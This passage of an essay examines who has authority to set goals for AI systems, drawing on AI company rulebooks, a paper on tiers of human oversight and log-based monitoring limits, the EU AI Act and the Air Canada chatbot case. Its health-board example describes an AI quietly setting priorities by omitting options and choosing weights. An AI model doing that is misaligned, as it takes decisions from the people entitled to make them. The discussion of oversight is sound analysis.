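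Another AI system can be a principal, because that status depends on its role. When Claude hands parts of a job to copies of itself, it acts as their operator or user, and what they send back is information. Authority doesn't grow as it passes down such a chain. If one agent tells another that the health board has approved a payment, the second agent has only a report of an approval, which it may need to check. An AI system can therefore direct other systems' work under these rules, but only if someone with the authority to do so gave it that role.

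The constitution allows Claude to change people's minds with evidence, demonstrations and good arguments, and to appeal to emotion or self-interest if the appeal is accurate and relevant. It rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Anthropic adds that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. It also asks Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, since nudging so many people at once could affect a whole society. Flattering the chair of the health board would break these rules, but citing the statistic about toddlers' deaths might not, if the report gave the figure for screening in the same form. An AI system that followed all these rules would influence the board fairly, but it would have no more right to set the board's goals than before.

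Claude should also refuse to help anyone gain or keep power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Under the constitution, it should consider whether the power comes from a fair process or from fraud and coercion, whether courts, elections or a free press can check it, and whether those seeking it act in the open. This takes a good deal of judgement, but Claude uses it only to decide whether to refuse. Refusing doesn't give Claude the authority to set a different goal, just as a nurse who won't take part in an operation she thinks wrong doesn't get to choose another operation.

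The constitution gives Anthropic's official processes the final say on safety. Anthropic bases this on its responsibility, under current laws and norms, for training and overseeing Claude, and doesn't claim to be wiser than others. It also argues that a system which chose its own overseer would be dangerous. These are better reasons than having made Claude. But responsibility for harm justifies only as much control as preventing harm requires, and the constitution covers far more than that, including how Claude should handle contested political topics.

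### Clarifying a goal and setting one

An AI system often has to work out what its principal meant, and it can easily end up deciding for her in the process. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes clarifying an existing intention, which supplies information and which anyone can do, from establishing or revising a goal, which requires the principal's authority. That authority comes from rules an institution has adopted.

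Suppose the health board has resolved to cut deaths from infectious disease, and the system has to determine whether that includes influenza. If the members discussed influenza and meant to include it, their intention is a fact the clerk can look up in the minutes. If influenza never occurred to them, they had no intention about it, so including it is a new decision. That decision belongs to the board even if the system correctly predicts that all nine members would vote for it.

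It isn't always clear whether a system is clarifying a board's goals or setting them, and a system that called every guess a clarification could set most of the goals without anyone objecting. A cautious board could require the system to ask whenever what the members have said fits two readings that would lead to different programmes. Under that rule, the decision whether to count deaths or years of life belonged to the board.

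Li and colleagues sort tasks into five tiers by how easily someone can verify the output, how long and irreversible the work is, how contested the goal is, and how much accountability the task requires.

| Tier | Examples | Where people come in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mechanically verifiable | Checking proofs, reconciling payments | They write and review the specification |
| 2. Statistically auditable | Recommending items, sorting content | They design regular audits of samples |
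| 3. Long-chain, open-ended | Long-running agents, self-driving cars | They set checkpoints and handle exceptions, with a check before anything irreversible |
| 4. Goal-generating | Research agendas, policy goals, school curricula | The principal sets and revises the goal, and AI supplies analysis and advice |
| 5. Accountability-terminal | Medical sign-off, court decisions | An answerable person signs where the rules require one |

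One job can fall into several tiers. An agent that writes code for a new training method may do work in the first three tiers, while the decision to pursue the method belongs in tier 4 and its release may belong in tier 5. Anthropic's 26% could rise to 60% entirely through work in the first three tiers, with people still choosing every research goal.

For tier 3, Li and colleagues calculate how far apart the checks can be. Say each unit of work is correct with probability at least p, given that the earlier ones were. A stretch of L units is then free of errors with probability at least p^L. If the designers want that figure to be at least τ, the longest stretch they can allow is

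L* = ln τ / ln p, rounded down

With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, this gives 13 units. Raising p to 0.99 gives 68. As systems become more reliable, people can check them less often. But p measures how well a system carries out a goal it already has. A system with p = 0.9999 could go thousands of steps without a check and would still need someone else to decide whether the city should prefer screening to vaccination.

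The paper also gives a formal argument that it is sometimes impossible to tell from a system's own records whether it has drifted from its goal. Suppose the health board's system has been maximising years of life. Its logs would look the same whether the members had approved that reading at a meeting or had never heard of it. A monitor that read only the logs would have to give the same verdict in both cases, and would be wrong in one. The missing information has to come from outside, at a point Li and colleagues call an anchor.

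This is correct, but it doesn't establish Li and colleagues' larger claim, that human judgement is an "ineliminable structural requirement" of AI systems that serve human purposes. The argument about records shows that something outside the records must supply the information, and a database of council minutes could do that. Li and colleagues assume that people must authorise the goal, because they consider only systems that serve human purposes and define the principal as a person or institution with the authority to set the goal. This is a reasonable moral and legal starting point, but no theorem supports it.

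Li and colleagues' treatment of tier 4 also leaves a gap. Keeping AI to analysis and advice protects the board's right to decide, but the board can still end up choosing from three programmes that the AI system selected using a weight the system chose. They insist that a person who signs off on a decision in tier 5 needs evidence, time and real power to intervene. People who set goals on an AI system's advice need the same things, including some way to see the options that the system dropped.

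### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates both influence and oversight. Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques under certain conditions. The technique must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies whether distorting people's behaviour is the system's objective or only its effect. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

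These conditions are hard to meet. An assistant that tricked a widow out of her savings would probably meet them. The brief that left out the evening cancer van probably would not, because a prosecutor would have to show that the omission was manipulative or deceptive and that funding vaccination significantly harmed someone. The ban does not cover honest persuasion, no matter how many boards it sways. Article 5 therefore protects people's ability to decide in the worst cases but does not settle who is entitled to decide.

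Article 14 covers oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who qualifies for public benefits. As Li and colleagues explain, it requires designs that let people oversee a system effectively during use, to a degree that suits its risks and autonomy. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover.

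The health board's system may not count as high-risk. The Act's list includes systems that public authorities use to judge whether particular people qualify for health services, but choosing between vaccination and screening for a whole city is not that kind of judgment. If so, Article 14 would protect a resident whom software wrongly refused a benefit but would not cover a system that shaped the priorities of 180 cities. Even where it applies, the article aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An overseer can stop a system that endangers patients, but the Act gives the overseer no say in the system's "intended purpose", which the company that supplies it defines.

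A Canadian case settled the simpler question of who is responsible for what an AI system tells people. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction afterwards, but the airline didn't allow this. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, called this a remarkable submission. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

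The tribunal found that Air Canada had carelessly misled a customer, Moffatt. It did not find that the chatbot had changed the airline's fare policy, and another bereaved traveller couldn't have claimed a refund based on Moffatt's conversation. The chatbot affected what Moffatt did and what the airline owed him, but it had no authority over fares. Although the decision doesn't bind other courts, Li and colleagues sensibly conclude from it that an institution should specify who may set and revise the standards its system states, because the institution answers for them.

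### Whether the companies are entitled to set the goals

OpenAI and Anthropic each put themselves at the top of the hierarchy their models follow. A critic can reply that if a chatbot has no right to choose a city's health priorities because nobody gave it that right, then a company in San Francisco has no such right either, and can't gain it by writing a document that gives itself the final say.

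The companies' rules determine which instructions a model follows, but not whether the person giving them has any right to decide the matter. Suppose the board's clerk tells the system to set the weight on lives at 0.8. He is the user, so the system should do as he says. But the city never gave clerks the authority to make that decision, so the resulting ranking would have no more standing than a private note. Users are usually entitled to decide when they set goals for themselves, such as how to spend a free weekend, but often aren't when they use an AI system on behalf of others.

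Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem but leave it to society to judge whether the principal's standard is legitimate. That is fair for a paper about designing oversight, but a system could meet all of their requirements while faithfully serving a usurper.

OpenAI argues that its hierarchy keeps it out of moral disputes. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company wants to benefit humanity but doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. If OpenAI trained them to pick which instructions to follow by its own idea of the social good, it would end up "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a strong argument against a model that overrules its users whenever it thinks they are wrong. It is a weaker defence of OpenAI's own position, because whoever writes the root rules has already decided what counts as harm and which of several values gives way when they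 conflict. The company can revise those decisions at any time, and users can't change them.

Some of those decisions have an ordinary justification. A company may refuse to sell a product that helps people make weapons, as a chemist may refuse to sell poison. It may also choose its own research projects, as firms generally can. This justification doesn't cover choices that decide something for people who are neither the company's customers nor its staff. The clearest example is how fast to develop AI systems that might escape human control, and both companies seem to accept this. OpenAI writes that whether and how to proceed with AI that improves itself must depend partly on "informed democratic choices". In a report that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes, it also argues that democratic governments, rather than private companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules.

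Such statements don't give the public any power. OpenAI could repeat them every month and still make all the decisions, because no legislature has taken over those decisions. A statement of principle may make later regulation easier to pass, but it can also make a company look authorised to make these decisions when it isn't.

Several people have therefore proposed asking the public directly. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) argue that people should set the central aims of AI systems on the basis of social ethics and the common good. For example, they say programmers should not decide alone whether a self-driving car puts passengers or pedestrians first in a crash, because that is a matter for "societal agreement". That seems right, but they also note that people from different cultures disagree about such cases. Reaching an agreement would require a procedure for settling disagreement,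 and someone with the authority to choose it.

The companies have run small experiments with public input. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the results. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people in different countries about how its models should behave and changed parts of its Model Spec in response. OpenAI has also invited comments on the October 2026 version.

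A company learns things from these exercises, and a rule that most people reject is a poor candidate for a default. But they are only consultations, because the company chose the questions and the sample and decided which answers to adopt. A thousand Americans also have no standing to choose principles for users in Albania. Public input would come closer to authority if the company committed in advance to adopting the result on a stated question, such as how a model should present both sides of a referendum, and if a public body chose the participants and could enforce the commitment.

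For many goals, a smaller group already has the right to decide, so there is no need to ask the whole world. The weight on lives belongs to the health board and the residents it acts for. A supplier that leaves the weight blank until the board fills it in doesn't need a global survey, or much legitimacy of its own. But it can't leave every choice to its customers. If one city allowed a model to explain how to culture a dangerous virus, every other city would be at risk. The companies make choices like that in place of a public authority that mostly doesn't exist yet.
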